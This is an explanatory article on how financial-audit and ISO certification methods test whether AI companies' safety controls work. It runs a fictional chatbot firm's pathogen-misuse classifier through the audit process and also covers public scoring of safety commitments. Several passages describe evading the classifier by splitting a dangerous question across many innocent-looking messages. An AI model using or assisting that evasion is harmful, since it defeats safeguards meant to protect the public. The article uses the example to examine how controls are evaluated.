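# How certification standards test whether AI risk controls work

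## Commitments, controls and what "effective" means

AI companies publicly promise to keep their systems from causing harm, for example by testing new models before release, filtering dangerous requests and protecting model files from theft. Each such promise is a commitment, and it should be backed by at least one control, a specific measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a filter, an approval step or a rule about who may open a file. Customers, insurers and governments increasingly want someone outside the company to check whether the controls work. Auditors and certifiers do most of this checking, using methods their professions developed for company accounts, manufactured goods and computer security.

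Outsiders have little success judging for themselves whether a company's controls work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that more openness would not solve this, because companies have good reason to keep many of the relevant details confidential and because interpreting them takes expertise. They propose independent auditors with deep access, but several of them work for organisations that carry out or sell such checks, so they have an interest in that remedy. Their diagnosis is harder to dispute, since someone who reads about a filter in a policy document has no means of finding out whether anyone switched it on.

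A measure can be called a "control" even if it doesn't work as intended. ISO 31000, the international guideline on managing risk, defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. The European Union's railway agency reproduces the definition's warning in its glossary that controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume (ERA's *Control*).

### One filter, five questions

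Larkspur is a fictional company that runs a chatbot. Its safety policy states that it screens every conversation about dangerous pathogens with a misuse classifier, an automated filter that judges whether a request or an answer is dangerous. Someone who asks whether this control is effective could be asking any of five things:

1. Did Larkspur promise it?
2. Does the classifier exist, and is it in use?
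3. Would it reduce the risk if it ran as described?
4. Did it run as described, every time it should have, throughout the period?
5. Did harm become less likely or less severe because of it?

The promise matters because an auditor needs something definite to check against. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the common vocabulary of the world's certifiers and testers, calls this a specified requirement. It can be detailed or general, but the auditor must have it before the audit starts. If Larkspur had written that it "takes biological misuse seriously", an auditor could hardly find it in breach. A breach of the sentence it did write would be much easier to establish because of the word "every", but someone at Larkspur still decides which conversations count as being about dangerous pathogens.

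Checking whether the control exists is often harder than it sounds. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, treats this as a separate test called implementation. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* gives the example of an agency that has a sound policy on estimating costs but never tells the offices that are supposed to follow it. Larkspur's version would be a classifier that one team built for the consumer app, while the team that sells access to businesses never heard of it.

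Design effectiveness is whether a control would reduce the risk if it ran as described. The usual definition comes from *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing financial controls issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US-listed companies. Under *AS 2201*, the auditor assesses whether a control could prevent or detect a serious error or fraud if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. If Larkspur's classifier judges each message on its own, a user who spreads one dangerous question over twenty innocent-looking messages will get an answer even though the classifier works as Larkspur intended.

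Operating effectiveness means that the control ran as described, every time it should have, over a stated period. Suppose Larkspur repairs the design so that the classifier judges whole conversations. In March, demand surges, the classifier takes too long to respond, and Larkspur's software lets conversations through unscreened for nine days. Each of those conversations is a deviation, a tested instance in which the control did not run as described. Larkspur has broken its commitment even though the control's design is sound.

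The PCAOB accepts that a control may deviate occasionally and still count as effective, because financial controls offer reasonable assurance, not certainty. That is sensible for invoices, where most errors are small. It is much less clear what deviation rate an auditor should accept in a filter for pathogen questions, where one missed conversation could matter more than all the others combined.

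GAO and the PCAOB draw the line between design and operation in slightly different places. For GAO, a badly designed control cannot be operating effectively, even if it runs exactly as designed. The PCAOB asks only whether the control is operating as designed and whether the person performing it is capable of doing so. The PCAOB's narrower sense is more useful for a classifier because it separates two failures that need different repairs. Larkspur would have to rebuild a classifier that misses split questions, but after the March failure it needs more servers, or software that blocks a conversation when the classifier doesn't respond.

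Three rates measure how well a control works. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the control examines, the catch rate is the share of harmful cases it detects among those it examines, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags among those it examines. Suppose Larkspur has 100,000 conversations about pathogens in a year, 1,000 of them harmful, and its classifier has coverage of 90%, a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%. If harmful conversations are as likely to be examined as the rest, the classifier detects 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of them, or 720. Of the 280 it misses, 100 were never examined and 180 were examined and passed. It also flags 1,782 of the 89,100 harmless conversations it examines, so about seven in ten alarms are false. The 72% figure is optimistic because people who mean harm look for unscreened routes, which makes their conversations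 less likely to be examined.

None of these figures measures the control's effect on risk, which is whether it made harm less likely or less severe. The 720 detected conversations cannot be counted as prevented harms, because the chatbot would have refused in some of them anyway. Some users will have taken the same question to another company's chatbot, and many users could never have acted on the answer. Measuring the effect requires estimating what would have happened without the classifier, and records of the classifier's work cannot provide that estimate.

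The US standards agency NIST wants assessors of security controls to determine whether the controls are implemented correctly, operating as intended and "producing the desired outcome". In NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, that outcome is that the system meets its security and privacy requirements, so the assessment doesn't directly test whether the controls reduce harm.

A year without known harm would not show that Larkspur's controls are effective either. The PCAOB has auditors grade a faulty control by whether there is a reasonable possibility that it would let a misstatement through and how large that misstatement could be, regardless of whether one has occurred. By the same reasoning, a classifier that anyone can evade is a serious deficiency even if nobody has evaded it yet.

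### How auditors of accounts came to separate design from operation

The distinction took its present form in the audit of financial controls, the checks inside a company that keep its accounts accurate. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, requires a listed company's management to assess in every annual report how effective these controls were at the end of the financial year. The company's outside accounting firm must then attest to that assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* records complaints that the work was too costly for small and medium-sized companies.

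Congress used the single word "effectiveness" in the Act that created the PCAOB. The PCAOB had to turn that word into work an auditor could carry out, and it separated testing a control's design from testing its operation. Its first standard on the subject, in the version that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published for comment, already had separate headings for the two. The replacement, adopted in 2007 and now called AS 2201, kept them.

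Auditors want evidence that a control is well designed and that it operates as intended, because it can fail in either way. Suppose a company requires two managers to approve any payment above $10,000. A clerk can get around this rule by splitting an $18,000 invoice into two $9,000 payments, which is a flaw in its design. If one manager is on holiday and the other signs twice, the failure is in the rule's operation, not its design.

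The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test of a control's operation by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Inquiry, meaning asking people, is the weakest, and the PCAOB does not accept it on its own. The other three, from weaker to stronger, are observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. At Larkspur, an auditor could ask an engineer whether the classifier ran in March, watch it run today, read the March logs, or put stored March conversations through the classifier again and compare the results with the logs.

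The PCAOB requires less for testing a control's design. It is ordinarily enough for an auditor to follow one transaction through the company from start to finish, asking questions and reading documents along the way. The analogy with AI is weaker here. An experienced accountant can think through a two-signature rule and foresee that someone could evade it by splitting an invoice. But finding out whether a classifier catches 80% or 40% of harmful conversations requires attacking it, because nobody can work that out from a description.

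Another problem is that a section 404 opinion concerns the state of the controls at year-end. If a company replaces a weak control during the year, and the new one has run long enough for the auditor to test, the auditor need not test the old one for that opinion. Larkspur could leave its filter broken in March, repair it in June and still earn a clean opinion in December, but its commitment covers every conversation, including those in March. A clean opinion also would not show that the classifier in particular works, because the auditor's opinion is on the company's financial controls as a whole and the PCAOB does not require enough evidence to support an opinion on each one.

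Financial auditors can also check a company's controls against its accounts, which the same firm audits. If the firm finds a material error in the accounts that the controls would have missed, the PCAOB treats the error as a sign of a material weakness, a control failure serious enough that the company cannot call its financial controls effective. Larkspur's auditor has no comparable check, because nobody has a list of the harmful conversations that the classifier let through, and the harm from one of them may occur months later or in another country, if it occurs at all.

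GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) requires federal managers to design, implement and operate their controls. Auditors have brought the same distinction between design, implementation and operation into the schemes that AI companies now use.

### Who checks, and what the reader receives

Auditing, certification and testing differ in who requests them, who does the checking, what criteria they use, and what they produce. News reports and company websites tend to use "audited", "certified" and "tested" interchangeably.

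| Activity | Who asks | Who checks | Against what | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The company, often because customers want it | An independent certification body | A published standard | A certificate with a stated scope |
| Attestation, in the accountants' sense | The company, its customers or the law | An independent accounting firm | A claim by management, judged by set criteria | A formal opinion, usually inside a longer report |
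| Accreditation | The certification body | An accreditation body | Standards for certifiers | Formal recognition that the certifier is competent and impartial |
| Internal audit | The company's board or managers | Employees, or consultants under the company's control | The company's own rules and any standard it has adopted | Usually nothing, since the report stays inside |
| Model evaluation | The developer, a government institute or a researcher | The developer's staff or outside testers | A set of tasks or attacks, sometimes with a pass mark | Scores, or a description of how the model behaved |

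Accountants and certifiers use the word "attestation" differently. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it covers any statement that an object has been shown to meet its requirements, so certification is one kind of attestation, and a company's statement about itself, called a "declaration", is another. If Larkspur hires a consultant to do its internal audit and controls the work, ISO/IEC still classes the audit as a first-party activity, as if Larkspur's own staff had done it. Under the PCAOB's rules, an outside auditor may make some use of internal auditors' work. How much depends on how competent and objective they are, and the amount decreases as the risk associated with the control increases.

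ISO publishes many of the standards but doesn't certify anyone; separate certification bodies do that. Accreditation is a check on those bodies, and it isn't compulsory. Bodies that certify companies' AI management now have a dedicated standard, ISO/IEC 42006. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) reports that it adds competence requirements for them.

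AI companies often cite three schemes as proof of good practice. ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO (2023) describes as the first international standard of its kind, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews it uses to set objectives and check that it meets them. SOC 2 is an American accountants' framework for examining a service provider's controls over security, confidentiality and similar matters. arc42's *SOC 2* notes that the examination results in an accountant's report, not a certificate. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Each certificate covers a specific product, which testers attack every quarter, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*.

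Larkspur could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because it has a sound procedure for choosing and reviewing its controls, but the certificate would not include the classifier's catch rate. A SOC 2 report could cover the nine days in March if the accountants examined the classifier and the period they reviewed included March. Attacks on the finished product could expose the split-question trick regardless of the paperwork.

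Model evaluation is what AI researchers know best, and it is easy to expect too much of it. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. The audits they propose would do both. They warn against "abstraction error", in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company. For example, a tester who asks Larkspur's chatbot a thousand questions about pathogens in April may learn a lot about the chatbot without learning whether Larkspur screened its users' conversations in March.

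## What published documents show about kept commitments

The easiest way to check a company's promises is to read what it has published since making them. This doesn't require the company's permission, and several research groups have used the method to score companies. Published documents are good evidence that a promise exists but much weaker evidence that the company kept it, because the company writes them and chooses what to include.

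Most scoring studies use roughly the same method. Researchers break a broad promise into narrow questions and define what counts as a good answer to each. They then search the company's documents for answers, which graders score. They also have to decide how to treat questions on which the company has published nothing, and much of the argument about these scores is over that decision.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

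In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. The commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

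Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, citing a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers used only material that the companies had released by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if the documents fell short or the search found none.

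The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The association publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so its members may behave better, or they may just be better at documenting what they do.

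Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in their score table but is listed in their text among eleven companies that scored zero. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned any marks in this category.

Companies scored highest, at 92%, on marking audio and images so that people can tell an AI made them. That score is inflated because eight of the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks for a promise that didn't apply to them. Without those 32 marks, the overall score falls from 53% to 50%.

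Some commitments were too vague to grade confidently. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children". Meta received credit because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment, and they doubt that such broad commitments mean much.

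### Whether the promises are worth keeping

A company can keep all its promises by promising very little, so Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They assessed 12 safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the companies had agreed to publish these frameworks.

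*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Stelling and colleagues later used 65 narrower criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 75% or more on one it addresses thoroughly. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

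The results ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A hypothetical company with the best provision from every framework would score only 54%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

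Some of the criteria cover measurable standards that a safeguard must meet once a model reaches a given level of danger, which are what an auditor would most want to see. Larkspur, for instance, could promise not to release a model that gives expert help with pathogens unless its classifier's catch rate is at least 95%, and an auditor could test that. Companies scored worst on the part of the assessment that includes these standards, where the best result was OpenAI's 28%. Most of their documents would leave an auditor to set the pass mark. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

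Scores of this kind also age quickly. Anthropic earned its 34% for a policy dated May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and much broader. Its July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Besides company documents, the evidence includes safety test results, news reports and answers to a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts give letter grades in the areas they know and decide individually how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averages their grades.

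Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, although one passage of the report lists OpenAI's grade as a C+. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Study | What it grades | Who grades | If nothing turns up | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept their promises to the White House | Two of the researchers, then the team | A score of 0 | 13% to 83%, average 53% |
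| Stelling and colleagues | The content of 12 safety frameworks | Researchers at SaferAI | 0%, even if another company document covers the point | 8% to 34%, median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | Documents, test results and conduct of nine companies | Seven outside experts | Left to each expert's judgement | F to C+ |

The institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, so its grades don't independently confirm SaferAI's finding that the frameworks are weak. The index also reflects the institute's own aims. It includes two indicators that have no bearing on whether a control works, one for whether a company answered the institute's survey and another for whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

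The main limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little.

The index is more convincing on how promises have changed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. All four have since weakened or dropped the pledge, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put this finding in its headline. An auditor who checked each company only against its current framework would miss these changes, but comparing the framework with earlier versions would reveal them. Stelling and colleagues also found frameworks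 that had become weaker from one version to the next without a clear justification, and they recommend change logs.

### New York City's compulsory bias audits

All this evidence depends on what companies choose to publish, but New York City requires some employers to disclose audit results. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

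The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure.

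*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the earliest large study of the law, is now mainly of historical interest, but its central problem remains. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. About 95% of the employers had no audit report on their websites, but the researchers explain that nobody can tell how many of these were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no report on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have had an audit done and kept the result private. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a problem the paper calls "null compliance".

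Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers had a motive to withhold bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing was at most $547,500 a year.

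In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024 and judged them inadequate for evaluating bias. One reason is missing data about applicants. Suppose that, in the example above, another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. The true ratio for women would be 0.67, but the audit would still report 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that tools that appeared to satisfy the rule of thumb could often be violating it.

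*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can exclude data from particular periods if it discloses the choice. Under such a rule, Larkspur could leave March out of its figures as long as it disclosed the omission.

### What the city found and what the state's auditors found

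In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how well New York City enforces its AI hiring law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

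Some of these potential problems concerned the quality of the audits and the data behind them, while others concerned the auditors' independence or how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that sells help with such audits, give this breakdown in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The figure of 17 counts issues, not companies, and nobody has established that they were violations. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all of them.

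Even so, differences of opinion can't easily explain a gap between one and 17. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped with the statistics. Publishing the audits had made it possible to find the problems, but finding them still required someone to read the audits competently.

The 32 companies were also the easy cases, because the department took them from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. To find employers that had published nothing, the department relied on complaints, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has since agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it refused to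 set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

### Publication duties for frontier developers

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since written rules that require developers of the most capable AI models to publish or report information about them. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

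The fine in SB 53 makes a voluntary commitment enforceable. If Larkspur were large enough for the law to apply, and its framework said that it screens "every" conversation about dangerous pathogens, it could be fined for the nine days in March when it didn't screen them. The fine also gives its lawyers a reason to replace "every" with "where appropriate". SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company uses outside assessors, but as signed it didn't require any company to hire an auditor.

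New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. The Future of Life Institute lists both Acts, along with Illinois's SB 315, among state laws in force or due to take effect by mid-2026.

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it meets them by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. Signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office, the regulator in Brussels, so the main readers of these documents are officials, not the public. The Act lets the AI Office demand further documents and evaluate models itself, but doesn't require it to do so on any schedule.

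### Silent companies and fluent ones

Companies that score badly can fairly complain that researchers treat a lack of disclosure as failure. Of the eight commitments to the White House, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company describing in detail how it guards its model weights may also be helping thieves. They reply that each of their three security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without harm. That is a reasonable defence of a low mark for openness, but the mark still isn't good evidence of poor security.

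Silence under the hiring law can have different causes. When Wright and colleagues contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs to comply. The replies also turned up two audit reports that the students had missed. But one employer had taken down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8, without explaining why.

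The absence of a published document is good evidence of a broken commitment only if the company was clearly covered and clearly had to publish. The companies that signed the White House commitments were covered but mostly had no duty to publish. New York's employers had to publish only if they decided they were covered. SB 53 comes closer to meeting both conditions, so if a large developer published no framework, that would be strong evidence of a breach. The absence of published records of how often its filter ran would not be evidence of one, because the duty is to publish a framework, not logs.

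The opposite objection is that well-written documents earn points for controls that nobody has tested. Larkspur's promise to screen every conversation is firm and specific, so it would score well under a rubric that rewards "we will" over "we may consider". The failure in March would not lower its score, because nobody outside the company could see it. Stelling and colleagues accept that they grade whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor without the necessary expertise.

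The wording of a company's framework affects its ranking. In that study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, a website that also counted research and other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Outsiders have used published documents to catch at least one company breaking a commitment. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Outsiders noticed because xAI had promised to publish something and the document was missing. If a company broke a promise to screen conversations, there would be no missing document for outsiders to notice.

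Documents that read well but describe controls that don't work are a more serious problem than missing documents. Legislators can require companies to publish, but that doesn't ensure that the controls work. All 32 companies that the Comptroller's staff examined had published their audits.

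## How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit judges a company's AI management

Unlike readers of published documents, a certification auditor can examine internal records and meeting minutes and talk to the people who run a control. For AI companies, the main international standard for such audits is ISO/IEC 42001, which has seven clauses of requirements, numbered 4 to 10, and an annex of 38 controls. India adopted it unchanged in 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text.

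The auditor judges the management system, and the standard defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". Because the company does the planning, much of what the auditor can find depends on choices the company made months earlier.

### From scope to Statement of Applicability

Larkspur, the fictional chatbot company, would first choose the scope, meaning the part of its business that the management system covers. Under the standard, it has to consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators, but it doesn't have to include any particular product. Larkspur could certify its consumer app and leave out the service it sells to businesses, which lacks the misuse classifier. A customer might notice the omission by reading the scope carefully. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*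 (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) explains that the scope names the AI systems covered and the company's role, such as developer or user. Manimbo and Sigman both work for Schellman, an American firm that sells these audits.

Larkspur next assesses its risks. The standard doesn't fix the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so Larkspur sets its own criteria. It then estimates how likely each risk is and what the consequences would be for the company, for individuals and for society. It also has to assess the effects of foreseeable misuse, which includes asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen. The method must give consistent results when the company repeats it. Manimbo and Sigman expect a company to log its risks in a register and show it to the auditor.

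Larkspur then picks the controls it needs and compares its list with the 38 in Annex A to make sure it has left nothing out. Most of the 38 are instructions to define, document or assess something, and none of them is a misuse filter. Three are especially relevant to the classifier:

- A.6.2.4 requires measures for verifying and validating the AI system, with criteria for using them.
- A.6.2.6 requires the company to define how it will run the system, including how it will monitor performance.
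- A.6.2.8 requires event logs, at least while the system is in use.

Larkspur would add the classifier as a control of its own. Annex A states that a company need not use all 38 controls, although Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, lists compliance with them as a requirement for certification.

The result is the Statement of Applicability, in which the company lists every control it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and excluded. A designated manager must also accept the risk that remains. An outsider would learn more from the Statement than from the certificate, because the Statement would show whether the classifier was among the company's controls. But the company only has to make its list of controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

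### How the company measures and corrects itself

Once the controls are running, clause 8 requires Larkspur to monitor their effectiveness and to consider corrective action if they don't achieve the intended results. This is the closest the standard comes to requiring a check of whether the classifier works, and Larkspur must do that check itself.

Clause 9 covers measurement, internal audit and management review. Larkspur decides what to measure, how and when, and keeps the results as evidence. It could track the classifier's coverage, catch rate and false alarm rate. It could instead count blocked conversations, which is easier but much less informative, because the count falls both when fewer people ask about pathogens and when the classifier misses more of those conversations.

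Internal auditors must check whether the company follows its own rules and the standard's, and whether the AI management system is effectively implemented. They must be objective, so an engineer who maintains a classifier shouldn't audit it. Top managers then review the system, looking at trends in measurements, audit results and nonconformities, and record what they decide to change. The standard requires audits and reviews at "planned intervals", which the company sets.

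Clause 10 applies when something fails. After the nine days in March when conversations went unscreened, Larkspur would have to restart the classifier and deal with the consequences, perhaps by screening the stored conversations late. It would also have to find the cause and look for the same fault in its other filters. After repairing the software, it would have to check that the repair worked and record the whole episode.

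### Stage 1 and stage 2

The certification audit has two stages. Stage 1 tests whether the company is ready for the full audit and, according to Sigman, typically takes one or two days. The auditor focuses on the management system's design, mostly by reading policies and other documents. At Larkspur, the auditor should notice a missing Statement of Applicability at this stage.

Stage 2 usually lasts one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditor interviews staff, watches processes and collects evidence that the management system and the chosen controls are in use. A single auditor with ten working days, or about 80 hours, would have less than two hours on average for each of the seven clauses and 38 controls.

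For the classifier, an auditor who knew the subject might make these requests:

| Requirement | What the auditor would ask for | An answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and impact assessment (clause 6) | The register entry for pathogen misuse, including ways around the filter | Larkspur considered only ordinary users |
| Choice of controls (clause 6) | The classifier's entry in the Statement of Applicability, and the manager's acceptance of the remaining risk | The entry exists, but no manager accepted the risk |
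| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | The test plan, the pass mark and the results | Someone set the pass mark after seeing the results |
| Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Performance figures, and proof that an alert reaches someone when the classifier stops | Alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads |
| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Logs for a selection of days | There are no logs for nine days in March |
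| Internal audit and management review (clause 9) | The last audit report and the minutes of the review | The internal auditor checked only that the policy existed |
| Corrective action (clause 10) | The record of the March outage | "Restarted server", with no cause given |

These requests would produce good evidence about whether the classifier exists and whether Larkspur maintains it, but much less about its catch rate. The auditor would see Larkspur's own test results, and Sigman's account of stage 2 does not include the auditor trying to get past a filter.

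### Major and minor nonconformities

An auditor who finds a requirement unmet records a nonconformity and grades it as major or minor. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, defines a major nonconformity as one that affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results. According to the standard's notes, reproduced in ERA's *Major nonconformity*, a nonconformity could be major if there is significant doubt that effective process control is in place or that products will meet their requirements. Several minor nonconformities on the same issue can also add up to a major one, because together they could reveal a systemic failure.

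All other nonconformities are minor. Advisera, a consultancy, gives the example of a company that missed one daily data backup in a month. It adds that a minor nonconformity becomes major if the company doesn't resolve it by the deadline. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity, but it only has to accept the company's plan for correcting a minor one.

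If Larkspur's staff missed one of their weekly reviews of the classifier's alarms, that would be a minor nonconformity. An auditor who also found an unapproved change to the classifier's settings and a month without test results could treat all three together as a major nonconformity. Listing a classifier in the Statement of Applicability but never connecting it to the product would be a major nonconformity by itself.

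The auditor could grade the March outage as a minor or a major nonconformity, depending on how Larkspur handled it, even though the same number of conversations went unscreened in both cases. If Larkspur noticed the outage, took nine days to restore the service, then traced the cause and fixed the software, it did what clause 10 requires, and the auditor might record a minor nonconformity or none at all. If Larkspur learned of the outage from the auditor, evidently nobody was reading the monitoring data, and the auditor would have good grounds for a major nonconformity.

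Certifiers don't always apply the definition of a major nonconformity correctly. One wrote its own version, which reserved the major grade for findings with a "crucial impact" on the system's objectives. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, considered that this version did not comply with the standard. The association also cites the rule that auditors may not record a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement".

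A submission to European Accreditation objected that the definition works badly when a client has failed to meet a requirement but nobody can show whether the failure affects the system's capability, and argued that such cases should count as major. These cases are likely to be common in AI. For example, an auditor might find that Larkspur had not tested its classifier since the last update, and be unable to tell whether the update had made it worse.

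### Three years on one certificate

The certificate is valid for three years. Sigman explains that the auditor returns at 12-month intervals in the second and third years for a shorter surveillance audit, which focuses on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. To keep the certificate beyond three years, the company needs a full recertification audit.

Concentrating on clauses 8 to 10 makes sense because they contain the duties to monitor controls and correct failures. But a year between audits is a long time for an AI product. If Larkspur received its certificate in January, the first surveillance audit would come about ten months after the March outage. The auditor would then depend on Larkspur's records and on sampling at least one of the nine days. Event logging is an Annex A control, so that year's audit might not sample it.

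### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

Anyone can print a certificate, and Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed to be the first with ISO/IEC 42001 certification before the final draft of the standard had come out. To become accredited, a certifier must let an accreditation body review its procedures and watch it conduct an audit. The accreditation body repeats this process every year.

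Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone would not ensure that an auditor knew much about AI, because that standard covers management systems of every kind. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* describes how the standard replaced separate rules for different industries with a common framework for competence. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds the requirements specific to AI.

The new standard's section on competence separates generic from specific technical knowledge and requires the certifier's personnel to demonstrate both knowledge and experience. The standard also covers the use of outside technical experts. A mandatory annex sets rules for audit time, and a separate annex gives example calculations. These rules should make it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering a shorter and cheaper audit.

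Better auditors would help most with finding flaws in a control's design. An auditor who has never attacked a chatbot may accept an impact assessment that omits the split-question trick, while one who has would ask why it's missing, since Larkspur must consider foreseeable misuse. But ISO/IEC 42006 binds certifiers and sets no level of performance that a certified company's controls must reach.

### The company sets its own targets

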